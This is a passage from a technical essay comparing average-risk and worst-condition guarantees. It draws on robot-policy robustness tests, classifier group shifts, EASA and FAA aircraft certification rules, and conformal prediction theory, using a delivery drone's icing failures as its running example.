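The result for each condition is also an average, so it can hide failures too. Fei and colleagues split layout changes into two groups and found that several policies did almost as well with additional objects on the table but much worse when the target object had moved. Rewording the instructions seemed to do little harm to OpenVLA-OFT, but when the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero and it tended to carry out the original task. The reworded instructions had still asked for the original action, so a policy could pass that part of the test while ignoring them.

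Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes together, with 2,000 repeated trials, and found that success was consistently lower than they would expect if the two changes acted independently. An engineer therefore can't infer how a policy will perform in poor light with a moved camera from its results under each change alone.

### Image classifiers and rare groups

The closest parallel to the drone's figures is an older experiment with image classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained a network in the ordinary way, by minimizing the average loss, to decide whether the person in a photograph had blond hair. The network classified 94.8% of the test photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those that showed blond men.

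Blond men appeared in 180 of the 19,962 test photographs, or 0.9%. If the network had done as well on them as on everyone else, its overall error rate would have fallen only from 5.2% to about 4.7%. The 95% interval for the error rate on blond men runs from about 51% to 66%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. People also don't find blond men especially hard to recognize. Most blond people in the training data were women, so the network could do well on average by treating signs of gender as evidence of hair color. Blond men were part of both the training and the test mixture, which makes this a clear case of an average hiding frequent failure.

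Sagawa and colleagues tried to remove the gap with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the average loss in the group where it is highest instead of the average loss over all examples. A small group therefore counts as much as a large one whenever it has the highest average loss. The method needs a group label for every training example.

This change alone did not help with the photographs. A large network can fit nearly all its training examples, including the rare ones, so every group's training loss is close to zero and there is no worst group to improve. The gap appears only on new photographs. When the researchers also kept the network from fitting its training data so closely, accuracy on blond men rose to about 87%, while average accuracy stayed above 93%.

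Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) later found a simpler remedy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, they got similar results by training on equal numbers of examples from each group, or by giving examples from small groups more weight. As with the replayed obstacle episodes in robot learning, much of the gap arose because examples from the group were rare in training. Both remedies require someone to identify the group beforehand, and neither bounds the remaining failure rate.

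## When is a low average not enough?

When a controller fails far more often in one operating condition than on average, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Aviation regulators have argued about such decisions since at least 1993, and they call the two competing measures average risk and specific risk.

Pullen, Walter and Enge (2011), in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, define average risk as the probability of an unsafe outcome when everything unknown varies according to its own probabilities. This is the average violation probability V. They knew of no single agreed definition of specific risk, so they defined it as the probability of an unsafe outcome if every credible event that someone could have known about is certain to happen. In practice, the analyst assumes the worst case for each such event, one risk at a time.

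The drone's average risk is 0.735%, but its specific risk is 60%, because icing is the worst condition for the landing software and someone could know that ice is forming.

### Two requirements for an automatic landing

Airliners also have automatic landing systems. To get one approved in Europe, a manufacturer has to satisfy *CS-AWO Issue 2*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's specification for all-weather operations. It limits where and how hard the aircraft may touch down. The manufacturer has to show that exceeding any of these limits is improbable when all variables, such as wind, weight and the quality of the radio guidance beam, follow their expected distributions. It also has to show this when one variable stays at its most critical value while the others vary as before.

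The table shows the probabilities that EASA accepts, although it allows other values where the characteristics of a particular aircraft justify them.

| Event at touchdown | Average: all variables vary | Limit: one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| More than 823 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | – |
| More than 914 m past the threshold | – | 10⁻⁵ |
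| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centerline of a 45 m runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Sink rate above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Sideways speed or slip angle above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The risk with one variable at its worst may therefore be up to ten times the average. The average requirement alone would allow a condition of weight p_k to have a risk of ε/p_k, which is more than ten times ε when the condition makes up less than a tenth of all landings, so the second requirement matters most for rare conditions. If the drone's software had to meet a 1% average and a 10% limit, it would fail the test because of its 60% failure rate in ice.

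The second requirement still averages over the other variables, because it sets only one at a time to its worst value. Suppose the aircraft's center of gravity is close to its rear limit in one landing in twenty. With the weight at its most critical value, the overall risk may be 10⁻⁵, so the risk when the center of gravity is also that far back may be as high as 10⁻⁵ divided by 5%, or 1 in 5,000. In Fei and colleagues' robot experiments, two changes together did more harm than expected from each alone, which suggests that such combinations are worth testing separately.

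EASA treats wind differently. When the variable at its worst is a wind variable, the accepted probability is the average figure "factored by" the cumulative probability of the reported wind. This probably means dividing by the share of landings with wind at least that strong. If 1% of landings have such winds, the accepted probability would be 10⁻⁴. This is the ceiling ε/p_k, which a system that meets the average requirement already satisfies, so on this reading the second requirement adds little for wind.

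EASA also does not accept rare use as an excuse for a high failure rate. Automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing, and the manufacturer may not scale the failure probabilities by the proportion of landings made automatically. Suppose an airline makes 1% of its landings automatically, in fog, and the failure probability in those landings is 10⁻⁴. They add only 10⁻⁶ to the airline's average, but EASA looks at the 10⁻⁴. In the notation used for the drone, this is v_k, and the 10⁻⁶ is p_k v_k.

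The specification applies the same reasoning to Category III approaches, in which the crew can wait until the aircraft is less than 30 meters above the runway to decide whether to land, or there is no decision height at all. These approaches must be at least as safe as the average precision approach with a decision height of 60 meters or more. A manufacturer cannot justify a higher risk on the grounds that such approaches are rare.

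The limit figures also have a second, more permissive use. The average figures cover all the runways where the aircraft might operate. At a particular airport, the manufacturer knows the altitude, the runway length and the terrain before the threshold, so EASA allows an assessment of that runway against the limit figures. A crew that lands there every day may therefore face ten times the average risk each time.

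Manufacturers cannot demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with real landings alone, because doing so at 95% confidence would take about three million landings without a failure. EASA reports that flight-test programs typically consist of 100 landings. If none of them fail, they show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, at the same confidence. Manufacturers therefore derive the small probabilities from simulation and use the flight tests to check the simulator.

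### What 80 landings can certify

Some aircraft have a head-up display that guides the pilot to touchdown. EASA considers the limit-risk demonstration unsuitable for these systems, presumably because a pilot has to fly every simulated landing. If wind is the most critical variable, EASA instead accepts 80 simulated landings in limiting winds, ten with wind from each of eight compass directions, if no more than 20% fail.

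That is a much weaker test. If all 80 landings succeed, the exact binomial bound on the failure rate in those winds is 3.7% at 95% confidence. If 16 fail, the most that EASA allows, the bound is about 29%. A system with a true failure rate of 25% in those winds would have about an 18% chance of passing. The pilots would have to fly about 300,000 landings without a failure to show by counting that the risk is no higher than 10⁻⁵.

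These failures are probably less serious than the touchdown events in the table. Elsewhere, EASA describes the same test as a limit on go-arounds, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. For comparison, in Category III operations the landing system may cause go-arounds in at most 5% of approaches. The 20% limit in the worst winds applies to abandoned landings, and showing a low crash rate would need separate evidence.

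A system could also fail in all ten landings with the wind from one direction and in six others, and still pass the test of 80 landings. Even if it succeeded in all ten landings with the wind from one direction, the bound on its failure rate for that direction would be 26%.

### Two requirements as a design loop

*A Civilian Aircraft Landing Challenge* (Biannic and Boada-Bauxell, 2016), by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, turned the average and limit requirements into a competition. It provided a simulation of a large airliner's last 1,000 feet of descent, and contestants had to write an autopilot for it. The best design would be the one that met both requirements in the strongest crosswind.

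The designer first tunes the autopilot on 2,000 simulated landings in which everything varies, including crosswind, weight, balance, temperature and runway slope. Once the average risks are low enough, she fixes the crosswind at the highest value she hopes to cover, such as 30 knots, and repeats the analysis with everything else varying. In real certification, engineers check the other critical parameters in the same way, one after another.

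If a limit risk is too high, the designer can adjust the autopilot to improve the worst condition, or exclude that condition by lowering the maximum crosswind. Adjusting the autopilot may make it less robust to another parameter, so she has to check the other risks again. With a lower maximum crosswind, the aircraft may land automatically on fewer days. According to Biannic and Boada-Bauxell, the A320 had approval for automatic landings in crosswinds of up to 20 knots and the A380 up to 30, while pilots could land an A320 by hand in 35.

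The average requirement would hardly do this. In the benchmark, crosswinds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 knots. If the designer extends the range to 30 knots, only about 1.6 landings in 100,000 have a crosswind between 29 and 30 knots. The autopilot could fail in about 6% of them without exceeding an average risk of 10⁻⁶, and a campaign of 2,000 random landings would probably include none. In the second campaign, all 2,000 landings have a 30-knot crosswind, and the accepted risk is 10⁻⁵. (The benchmark applies this figure without EASA's adjustment for rare winds.)

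Even so, 2,000 landings without a failure would show only that the risk is below about 0.15%. To reach 10⁻⁵, the designer fits a bell curve to each measured quantity, such as the sink rate at touchdown, and calculates how often that quantity would exceed its limit. This assumes that extreme landings follow the same curve as ordinary ones. Pullen and colleagues warn that such extrapolation is dangerous because bell curves almost never fit at such small probabilities. The second campaign tests the right conditions, but it does not remove this uncertainty.

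### Hidden faults and the average flight hour

The landing requirements mainly concern systems that work as designed. For equipment that breaks, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an average over the whole fleet. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) divides the number of times a failure is expected to occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of a type by their total flight hours. This average probability per flight hour must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less for a catastrophic failure, which usually destroys the airplane, and on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less for a hazardous failure, which greatly reduces safety margins or may kill a few people.

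This average can be low even when some airplanes have a much higher risk. Suppose a flight control has a backup, and the airplane crashes only if both fail. The main control fails once in a million flight hours. The backup can fail without anyone noticing, and is out of order on one flight in a thousand. The average probability of a crash is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets the target. But an airplane whose backup has already failed has a risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the average, and it keeps flying until a mechanic finds the fault.

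Engineers call the backup's fault a latent failure. The FAA limits such failures separately from the average. Designers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical, for instance by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. Where they cannot, they must shorten the time a failure can go unnoticed. One acceptable way is to keep this time multiplied by the failure rate at or below 1 in 1,000. Also, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable.

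These rules took about three decades to develop. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Transport Airplane and Engine (TAE) Issues Area Meeting Minutes* (2008), which include a report by the committee's working group on safety analysis, recount the history. The FAA first asked the committee for guidance on specific risk in 1993. By 1998 an earlier group had failed to settle the matter and recommended a draft based on average risk. European regulators adopted that draft in 2003, but by then the FAA had proposed changes to cover specific risk. Separate rules for thrust reversers, fuel tanks and flight controls added to the inconsistency.

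In March 2006, following a proposal from manufacturers, the FAA set up a new working group to define specific risk and, if necessary, recommend a standard approach for all critical systems (FAA, 2006). The group defined specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". It focused on conditions that leave an airplane one failure away from a catastrophe, or that raise the risk of a hazardous or catastrophic failure above the allowed average.

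The group also distinguished "actual" conditions from "potential" ones. Actual conditions can be identified for a specific flight before it begins, such as equipment that the crew know is out of order. Potential conditions, such as latent failures, exist on some flights, but nobody can say beforehand which ones. The group did not consider crosswinds and turbulence a concern in themselves, although it noted that assuming that some flight conditions were certain to occur could push the calculated risk above the average allowed.

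The members did not fully agree. At the 2008 meeting, a representative of GE Aviation said she had heard that group leaders kept some issues open after a majority had recommended closing them. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee nevertheless accepted the interim report without dissent. The final report reached the FAA in May 2010, two years after the original deadline, with seven dissenting opinions on latent failures.

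According to that report, regulators and manufacturers had been negotiating the permitted remaining risk separately for each design, using values from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The group recommended a consistent rule for new designs. It expected clearer guidance to improve safety but identified no measurable benefit. Industry saw consistency as the main advantage. The FAA used the group's recommendations in its 2024 guidance, which keeps the fleet average and adds the limits on latent failures.

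### The case for averaging

Pullen and colleagues think specific risk is a poor standard for most people outside aviation, and doubt that it always serves aviation well. Their example is satellite navigation. In the US, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) corrects GPS signals for aircraft and warns of faulty satellites, and a similar local system does so around a single airport. A receiver uses these broadcasts to calculate a protection level, a distance that its position error should exceed with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Designers make this distance large enough for the worst knowable circumstances. Ships, trains and cars can use the same broadcasts, but they get the same wide margins.

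One reason for the wide margins is a disturbance in the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that delays satellite signals. At an airport with a local system, a rare combination of circumstances could cause an error of 40 meters. Pullen and colleagues estimate that the probability is almost certainly below 10⁻¹⁰ per approach, yet engineers have to spend much of their safety effort on it. They inflate the broadcast error estimates until receivers reject every arrangement of satellites that could permit an error above 28 meters. Pilots then lose the service much more often, usually when nothing is wrong. If losing it makes flying less safe elsewhere, the precaution may not be the safest policy for air traffic as a whole.

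They also object that specific risk mixes how likely an accident is with how much someone will give up to avoid it, which a decision-maker needs to keep separate. An average-risk analysis gives a probability to which users can apply their own caution, whereas a specific-risk analysis already includes some caution because the analyst has assumed the worst. A harbor authority that adopts a specific-risk result also adopts preferences that aviation developed over decades, and it cannot tell how much of the figure comes from them.

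Specific risk makes it harder to decide whether a new sensor is worth buying. With average risk, an engineer can compare the risk with and without the sensor and weigh the difference against its price. Specific risk penalizes a system for everything another sensor might have revealed, even if that sensor would seldom help. Since each additional sensor usually brings less benefit than the last, most cost-effective systems leave some sensors out.

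Finally, Pullen and colleagues argue that studying a few strange worst cases can take time away from more likely dangers. If engineers assume that similar receivers fail independently, several failures at once look almost impossible. But a common cause could disable the receivers together, and an overworked team may never study that possibility. This objection is less specific to worst-case analysis than the others, because an average-risk analyst who assumes independence makes the same mistake.

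Protecting the worst condition can also increase the total number of failures. If the drone operator judged software only by its failure rate in ice, they would choose the change considered earlier, which helps in ice but slightly raises the average, and would lose one more drone in every 10,000 landings. The main reason to minimize the average is that doing so minimizes total failures.

Pullen and colleagues examined WAAS records from January 2004 to September 2010 to estimate how conservative the protection levels were. For each quarter, they found the largest position error and compared it with the protection level at the same place and time. On average, the protection level was 5.38 times the error vertically and 5.21 times horizontally. They proposed that users who accept average risk could divide the vertical levels by 4.0 and the horizontal levels by 2.5. Horizontal levels of 15 to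 20 meters would shrink to 6 to 8 meters, which could help a boat enter a narrow marina.

The records contain about 4.25 billion measurements, but measurements a second apart are nearly the same. Pullen and colleagues estimate that they amount to between 28 and 140 million independent samples. If errors exceeded the protection level with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁷, we would expect roughly 3 to 14 such cases. The largest errors were typically about a fifth of the protection level, which is good evidence that the existing levels are conservative on average.

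The evidence for the reduced levels is weaker. Even if no error had exceeded them, 28 million independent samples would show only that the rate is below 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, which is slightly above the target. Pullen and colleagues also chose the factors after seeing the data, and the horizontal factor leaves out a 12-meter error in Cleveland that they considered spurious. A disturbance that occurs less than once in seven years might be missing from the records, just as freezing rain could be missing from the drone's test log. Pullen and colleagues call their estimates preliminary and say that a full risk analysis would have to confirm them.

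### Choosing between the two

Whether a low average is enough depends largely on whether anyone can know the condition beforehand. Nobody can predict a single eddy over the landing pad, so an average over eddies is the best available figure for every landing. But a dispatcher who sees ice can use the failure rate for icing instead of the average. Supporters of average risk can agree with this, because they average only over what remains unknown.

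Average-risk and specific-risk analysts disagree about how to treat conditions that nobody knows but somebody could have known. Suppose the drone has no ice sensor. An average-risk analyst would give every landing a risk of 0.735%, while a specific-risk analyst would assume ice. The average is the more accurate forecast for a dispatcher who has no information about the weather. But the drone's maker decides whether to install a sensor, and has little reason to pay for one if the average is already low enough for a certificate. The FAA's approach to latent failures addresses this problem by requiring designers to make hidden faults visible where practical, without treating the worst case as certain.

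A bad condition also matters more if it persists. Five landings drawn at random from the drone's mixture have a 96% chance of all succeeding, but five landings in ice have a 1% chance. If all of a year's icy landings fall in one week, most of the year's drone losses happen in that week. The annual total is the same as if the losses were spread out, so an operator who only has to pay for replacements may not care. A clinic that depends on the drones for medicine would care, because it could wait out one failed delivery but not a week of them. The airplane with the broken backup is similar, since its risk stays high flight after flight.

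Averaging is easier to defend when everyone shares both the good and the bad conditions. Over a year, a customer whose deliveries arrive in all kinds of weather has a risk close to the average. But if all the icy landings are at one mountain village, its residents bear nearly all of the risk while customers on the coast get most of the safe deliveries, however low the average is. EASA's limit for a particular runway gives the people who use it some protection against such concentrated risk, although it allows them a higher risk than the average.

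The last consideration is whether the operator can refuse to run the system in the bad condition. If the dispatcher cancels every landing in ice, customers lose 1% of their deliveries and the failure rate in the remaining landings falls to about 0.14%. When refusing loses so few deliveries, there is little reason to accept a 60% failure rate in ice just because the average is low. Pullen and colleagues' objection is strongest where refusing would deprive users of a lot of service that would nearly always have worked.

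A rule against landing in ice doesn't help if ice forms after takeoff, because the drone still has to land. The operator then has to compare the software with the alternatives, much as EASA compares automatic landing with manual landing. If a remote pilot would crash in 80% of icy landings, the software is the better choice even though it fails in 60% of them.

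## What does conformal prediction show about guarantees for every condition?

Statisticians working on conformal prediction have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every exact condition, such as the particular weather a dispatcher sees, without assuming something about how outcomes depend on conditions. Guarantees for a limited list of conditions are possible, but they need more data.

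### How the method works

Suppose the drone's maker wants to predict the touchdown speed of each landing from the wind, the temperature and the parcel's weight, and to know how far off the predictions may be. In split conformal prediction, she divides her recorded landings into two parts and fits a model to one of them. For each landing in the other part, called the calibration set, she calculates the error, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual speeds.

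She then chooses a coverage level, 1 − α, which is the desired probability that the range contains the true speed. With n calibration landings, she sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. She uses that error as the margin on both sides of every new prediction.

For example, suppose nine calibration landings had errors of 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 31 cm/s. For 80% coverage, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 15 cm/s. If the model predicts 60 cm/s for the next landing, the range is 45 to 75 cm/s.

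*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) gives the short proof. If the new landing comes from the same mixture as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the true speed. The argument works for any model, although a poor model has large errors and so gives wide ranges.

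Higher coverage takes more data. For 90% coverage, the maker has to use the largest of her nine errors, 31. For 95%, she would need the tenth smallest error, but she has only nine, so the only range the method can guarantee is infinitely long. A finite range requires at least 19 calibration landings for 95% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

Sun points out that the range in this simple version has the same width for every input, which is a weakness. The drone's margin is 15 cm/s both in calm air and in ice, where the model's errors may be much larger.

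### On average or for each patient

The guarantee in this example is marginal coverage, meaning that the range contains the true value with the chosen probability on average over all cases. Conditional coverage means that it does so with that probability for each kind of case. Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for instance by 10 to 15 mmHg. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor could still be wrong about every patient under 25. If 4% of the patients were under 25, being right about 99% of the others would be enough.

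Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method that is wrong for 10% of men and never for women. If there are equally many men and women, the overall error rate is 5%. Vovk remarks that both groups might object to that figure.

He also measured such a gap in a collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam. His program gave each email a set of possible labels, which could contain one label, both or neither, and it made an error if the set left out the true label. He calibrated it on 999 emails for a target error rate of 5% and tested it on 1,000 others. Over eight random divisions of the data, the average error rate was close to the target at 5.75%, but it was 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam.

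### Why no method can cover every exact condition

Ideally, a method would have 95% coverage at every exact combination of wind speed, temperature and weight. Vovk proved a version of a result by Lei and Wasserman which shows that no useful method can guarantee this. If a method has conditional coverage of 1 − α for every possible distribution of the data, then at almost every exact condition its range is infinitely long with a probability of at least 1 − α.

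The proof relies on conditions that are missing from the data. Suppose a method gave short ranges for wind speeds around 12 m/s. We can pick a band of speeds near 12 m/s so narrow that the maker's data almost certainly include no landing in it. Suppose also that a second world is identical except inside this band, where touchdown speeds are spread evenly over an enormous range. The maker would almost certainly collect the same data in both worlds, so the method would give the same short ranges. In the second world, those ranges would nearly always be wrong inside the band. A method that guarantees coverage in every possible world therefore cannot give short ranges there. The test log without any freezing rain had the same problem, but here it affects every exact wind speed, because each one is as rare as freezing rain.

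Vovk proved a matching result for outcomes that can take only a few values, a setting closer to that of a safety certificate. If a landing can only pass or fail, a method with 99% coverage at every exact condition must include "fail" among the possible outcomes at least 99% of the time, even for a drone that never fails. A dispatcher could therefore almost never use the method to rule out a failed landing.

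These results apply only to conditions with zero probability, such as a wind speed of exactly 12 m/s. Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that a continuous measurement practically never repeats, so the data contain no second landing at the same speed from which to judge the spread. Icing, by contrast, makes up 1% of landings, so a maker with enough data can calibrate on icy landings alone.

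Another option is to make assumptions about how outcomes vary with conditions. If touchdown speeds change smoothly with the wind, landings at 11.9 and 12.1 m/s provide information about landings at 12 m/s. Barber and colleagues cite methods that use such assumptions to approach conditional coverage as the data grow. But smoothness is least plausible where conditions change abruptly, such as at the temperature where ice starts to form.

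### Every large enough group

Since a guarantee for each exact condition is out of reach, Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee for every set of conditions that makes up at least a share δ of the mixture. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, for example, the doctor would have to be right 95% of the time in every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients.

There is a simple way to achieve this, which is to demand marginal coverage of 1 − αδ instead of 1 − α. The proof takes one line. For any set of conditions with a weight of at least δ,

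αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and condition in the set) ≥ δ · P(miss | condition in the set)

Dividing by δ gives a conditional miss rate of at most α. The upper bound ε/p_k on a stratum's failure rate came from the same kind of division.

The doctor's ranges would need 99.5% marginal coverage instead of 95%. If the drone's maker wanted 99% coverage in every set of conditions with a weight of at least 1%, she would need 99.99% marginal coverage, and getting a finite range would require at least 9,999 calibration landings.

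Barber and colleagues call this solution unsatisfactory because the ranges become so wide. Their main theorem shows that no other method can do essentially better. If every exact condition has zero weight and a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α on all sets with a weight of at least δ, then

average length ≥ the smallest value of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ), for c between 0 and 1

Here L(1 − cαδ) is the shortest average length a range can have with marginal coverage of 1 − cαδ when the true distribution is known. The number c accounts for methods that sometimes report an empty range. A method can produce a range with that coverage, report it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and report an empty range otherwise, and still satisfy the guarantee. With c = 1, the method never reports an empty range and is the same as the one from the short proof. With c = 0, it reports the whole number line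 with probability 1 − α and an empty range otherwise, which satisfies even exact conditional coverage but gives no information about the outcome.

How much wider the guarantee makes the ranges depends on how often large errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere, the smallest value for α = 5% and δ = 10% occurs at c = 1, and the ranges must be at least 43% wider on average than the shortest 95% ranges, which may be tolerable. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often, the ranges must be ten times as wide.

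### Drawing a group around the failures

The theorem holds because a guarantee for all large sets of conditions also covers sets of outcomes. Suppose a very large but finite list of landings has a different exact wind speed for each landing. The wind speeds alone then identify the 10% of landings with the most surprising touchdown speeds. Those wind speeds form a set of conditions with a weight of 10%, so the guarantee must hold for that set.

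A sample from a long enough list is practically indistinguishable from a sample of the original mixture, so the guarantee must also hold for the most surprising tenth of that mixture. The ranges have to be wide to contain these extreme touchdown speeds 95% of the time.

The same construction limits what a test log can show about a controller. The second landing system from the earlier comparison fails in 0.735% of landings in every kind of weather. Each landing in its log has a slightly different wind speed, so the log would look the same if the software always failed at a finely scattered set of exact speeds that together occur in 0.735% of landings, and never failed at any other speed.

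Recording the weather therefore helps only with groups that the maker can name before the test, such as icing. If she has to allow for every conceivable set of wind speeds, no log can rule out a set with a weight of 0.735% in which the software always fails. For such sets, she cannot improve on the ceiling without further assumptions.

Few people would worry about failures at a scattered set of exact wind speeds. Barber and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a patient cares about accuracy for similar patients, not for an arbitrary group of dissimilar ones.

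### Limiting the guarantee to simple groups

Barber and colleagues therefore restricted the guarantee to sets from a chosen class, such as all ranges of wind speed, again with a weight of at least δ. To find the margin for a landing in a 12 m/s wind, their method takes every range of wind speeds that includes 12 m/s and contains enough calibration landings. It computes the margin each range would need on its own, at a coverage level very slightly above 1 − α, and uses the largest of these margins. They proved that this gives the promised coverage for any class of sets.

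Whether the resulting prediction ranges are short enough to be useful depends on how complicated the class is. Barber and colleagues measure this by the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which sets in the class can pick out every possible subset. Ranges of wind speed have a VC dimension of 2, because they can pick out every subset of two points, but no range can contain the lowest and highest of three points without the middle one. Balls in a space of d measurements have a VC dimension of d + 1.

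If the VC dimension of the class is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of data points, the lower bound on the length is the same as for all sets, so restricting the class brings no benefit. The class is then rich enough to contain a group that picks out the surprising outcomes. This result uses a version of the VC dimension that ignores exceptional arrangements of points, and it applies to a slightly stronger guarantee that covers all exchangeable data.

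Useful guarantees are possible when the VC dimension is below a constant times δn/log²(n), where n now counts only the calibration data. The method's ranges are then close to those it would produce given the true distribution of the errors. For δ = 1%, the expression δn/log²(n) is only about 1.2 with 10,000 calibration landings and about 52 with a million. Barber and colleagues do not give the value of the constant, so the maker can use their theorem to see how the need for data grows with complexity, but not to calculate how many landings to record.

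The method can also be overcautious in conditions where the model is accurate, because it always uses the largest margin. For many classes, nobody knows how to search through all the sets efficiently, a problem Barber and colleagues leave open.

### Calibrating each group separately

The problem is much easier when there are only a few groups. In Mondrian conformal prediction, the engineer sorts the calibration data into non-overlapping groups and calculates a separate margin for each. A new icy landing is ranked only against earlier icy landings, so the usual proof applies within the group. Vovk proved that the error rate in each group is then at most α on average over calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same construction for conditions that take a few distinct values, for intervals of a continuous measurement and for classes of outcome.

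When Vovk calibrated his program separately for email and spam, the average error rates became 5.10% and 5.15%, instead of 3.64% and 9.06%. The drawback was small for these two large groups. The share of messages that received both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%, while the share that received neither fell from 0.95% to 0.33%.

A guarantee for a rare group requires more landings in total. If the drone's maker has 1,000 calibration landings, only about ten are icy, but a 95% guarantee for icy landings needs at least 19 of them. Calibrating separately for ice would therefore give an infinitely long range. The highest guarantee with a finite range would be 10/11, or about 91%, using the largest of the ten errors. Ordinary conformal prediction on all 1,000 landings would give one finite range for all weather with a 95% guarantee overall, but that range might be wrong in every icy landing. An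 infinite range at least makes the shortage of icy data obvious. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall much below about 100 examples, which for icing would mean recording about 10,000 landings.

### Groups that overlap

Mondrian groups cannot overlap, but the groups that matter often do. For example, a landing can involve both gusty air and a heavy parcel. The maker could treat every combination as its own group, but each group would then contain fewer landings.

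Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for this case. The margin for a landing is the sum of one contribution from each group it belongs to, so a landing in gusts with a heavy parcel gets the gust contribution plus the heavy-parcel contribution. They fit the contributions by quantile regression, with a penalty of 1 − α for each unit by which a calibration error exceeds its margin and α for each unit by which it falls below.

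At the best fit, raising or lowering any one contribution would not reduce the total penalty. The two penalties balance within a group when a share α of its errors exceed their margins, apart from small corrections for errors exactly on the margin. The algorithm includes the new landing in the fit by trying possible values for its unknown error, so the balance applies to the new landing as well as to the old ones.

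For any finite list of groups, coverage within each group G is then at least 1 − α. If the errors have a continuous distribution, it is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) · weight of G)

With ten groups and 10,000 calibration landings, the last term is ten percentage points for a group with a weight of 1%, so a 95% range might have 100% coverage there. With 100,000 landings, the excess is at most one point. Gibbs and colleagues can remove this excess by adding a small random element to the method.

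The guarantee also holds when the mix of conditions changes. If the groups are calm air, gusts and icing, it holds for any new weighting of the three, including the mountain depot's 80%, 10% and 10%, as long as the distribution of landings within each group stays the same. The maker doesn't have to know the new weights when she calibrates. More generally, Gibbs and colleagues allow any finite list of functions that assign weights to conditions, so groups can have gradual boundaries.

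One test used a version of the method to predict violent crime rates in American communities. The goal was 90% coverage when communities were weighted by their share of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% only on the overall average, while this method also reached it under all four weightings. It did not promise equal coverage by age or income, but it could estimate where coverage would fall short. Its ranges missed the true rate too often in older communities and too rarely in rich ones.

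In a second experiment, the groups were unknown at the time of prediction. The task was to identify from a microscope image which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Image quality varied between laboratory experiments, but a new image is not labelled with its experiment. Gibbs and colleagues trained a model to estimate which experiment an image resembled, and used these estimates in place of groups. Ordinary conformal prediction gave very uneven coverage across experiments and cell types, while the new method gave coverage close to the target for all of them. A drone without an ice sensor might similarly estimate the chance of ice from its motor currents, although the guarantee would then apply to the estimates and not to ice itself.

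A longer list of groups or functions has drawbacks. When Gibbs and colleagues added measurements unrelated to the outcome, the ranges became wider and the worst deviation from the target coverage grew. With infinitely many functions, exact guarantees are again impossible, and their method estimates the shortfall instead.

Recent work also relaxes the goal of coverage in every condition. Hore and Barber (2023) guarantee coverage given a random point near the new condition. Lee and Ren smooth the conditional miss rate over nearby conditions, then limit an average of a power of the smoothed rate, such as its square.

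### A formal bridge to scenario optimization

O'Sullivan and colleagues proved their link between conformal prediction and the scenario approach in both directions.

Calibration can be treated as a scenario problem with one decision variable, the margin. Each calibration error is a scenario that requires the margin to be at least that large. In the example with nine landings, the maker discards the largest error and chooses the smallest margin that satisfies the other eight, which is 15. If she discards the r largest of m errors, the average probability of a miss is exactly (r + 1)/(m + 1), provided no two errors are equal. Discarding one of nine gives 20%, which matches the 80% coverage.

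The scenario approach also shows how much the miss rate varies from one calibration set to another. If r of m errors are discarded, the upper limit on the miss rate at a given confidence equals the exact binomial bound for r failures in m test runs. For the nine landings, the maker can only be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most about 43%, more than twice the average of 20%.

In the other direction, O'Sullivan and colleagues start with a convex scenario problem in which exactly d scenarios always determine the solution. They score each scenario by the value of its constraint function, which is positive when the design violates the constraint. At a coverage level of 1 − d/(m + 1), the conformal prediction set contains exactly the scenarios that the design satisfies, so the conformal guarantee gives the scenario bound of d/(m + 1) on the average violation probability. They have not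 yet extended this proof to problems in which fewer than d scenarios determine the solution.

### Unlucky data and bad weather

These shared formulas fix at most the calibration data, not the operating condition. Both kinds of guarantee are called "conditional," so they are easy to confuse.

| Guarantee | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage | Nothing | Calibration data, condition and outcome |
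| Coverage given the calibration data | Calibration data | Condition and outcome |
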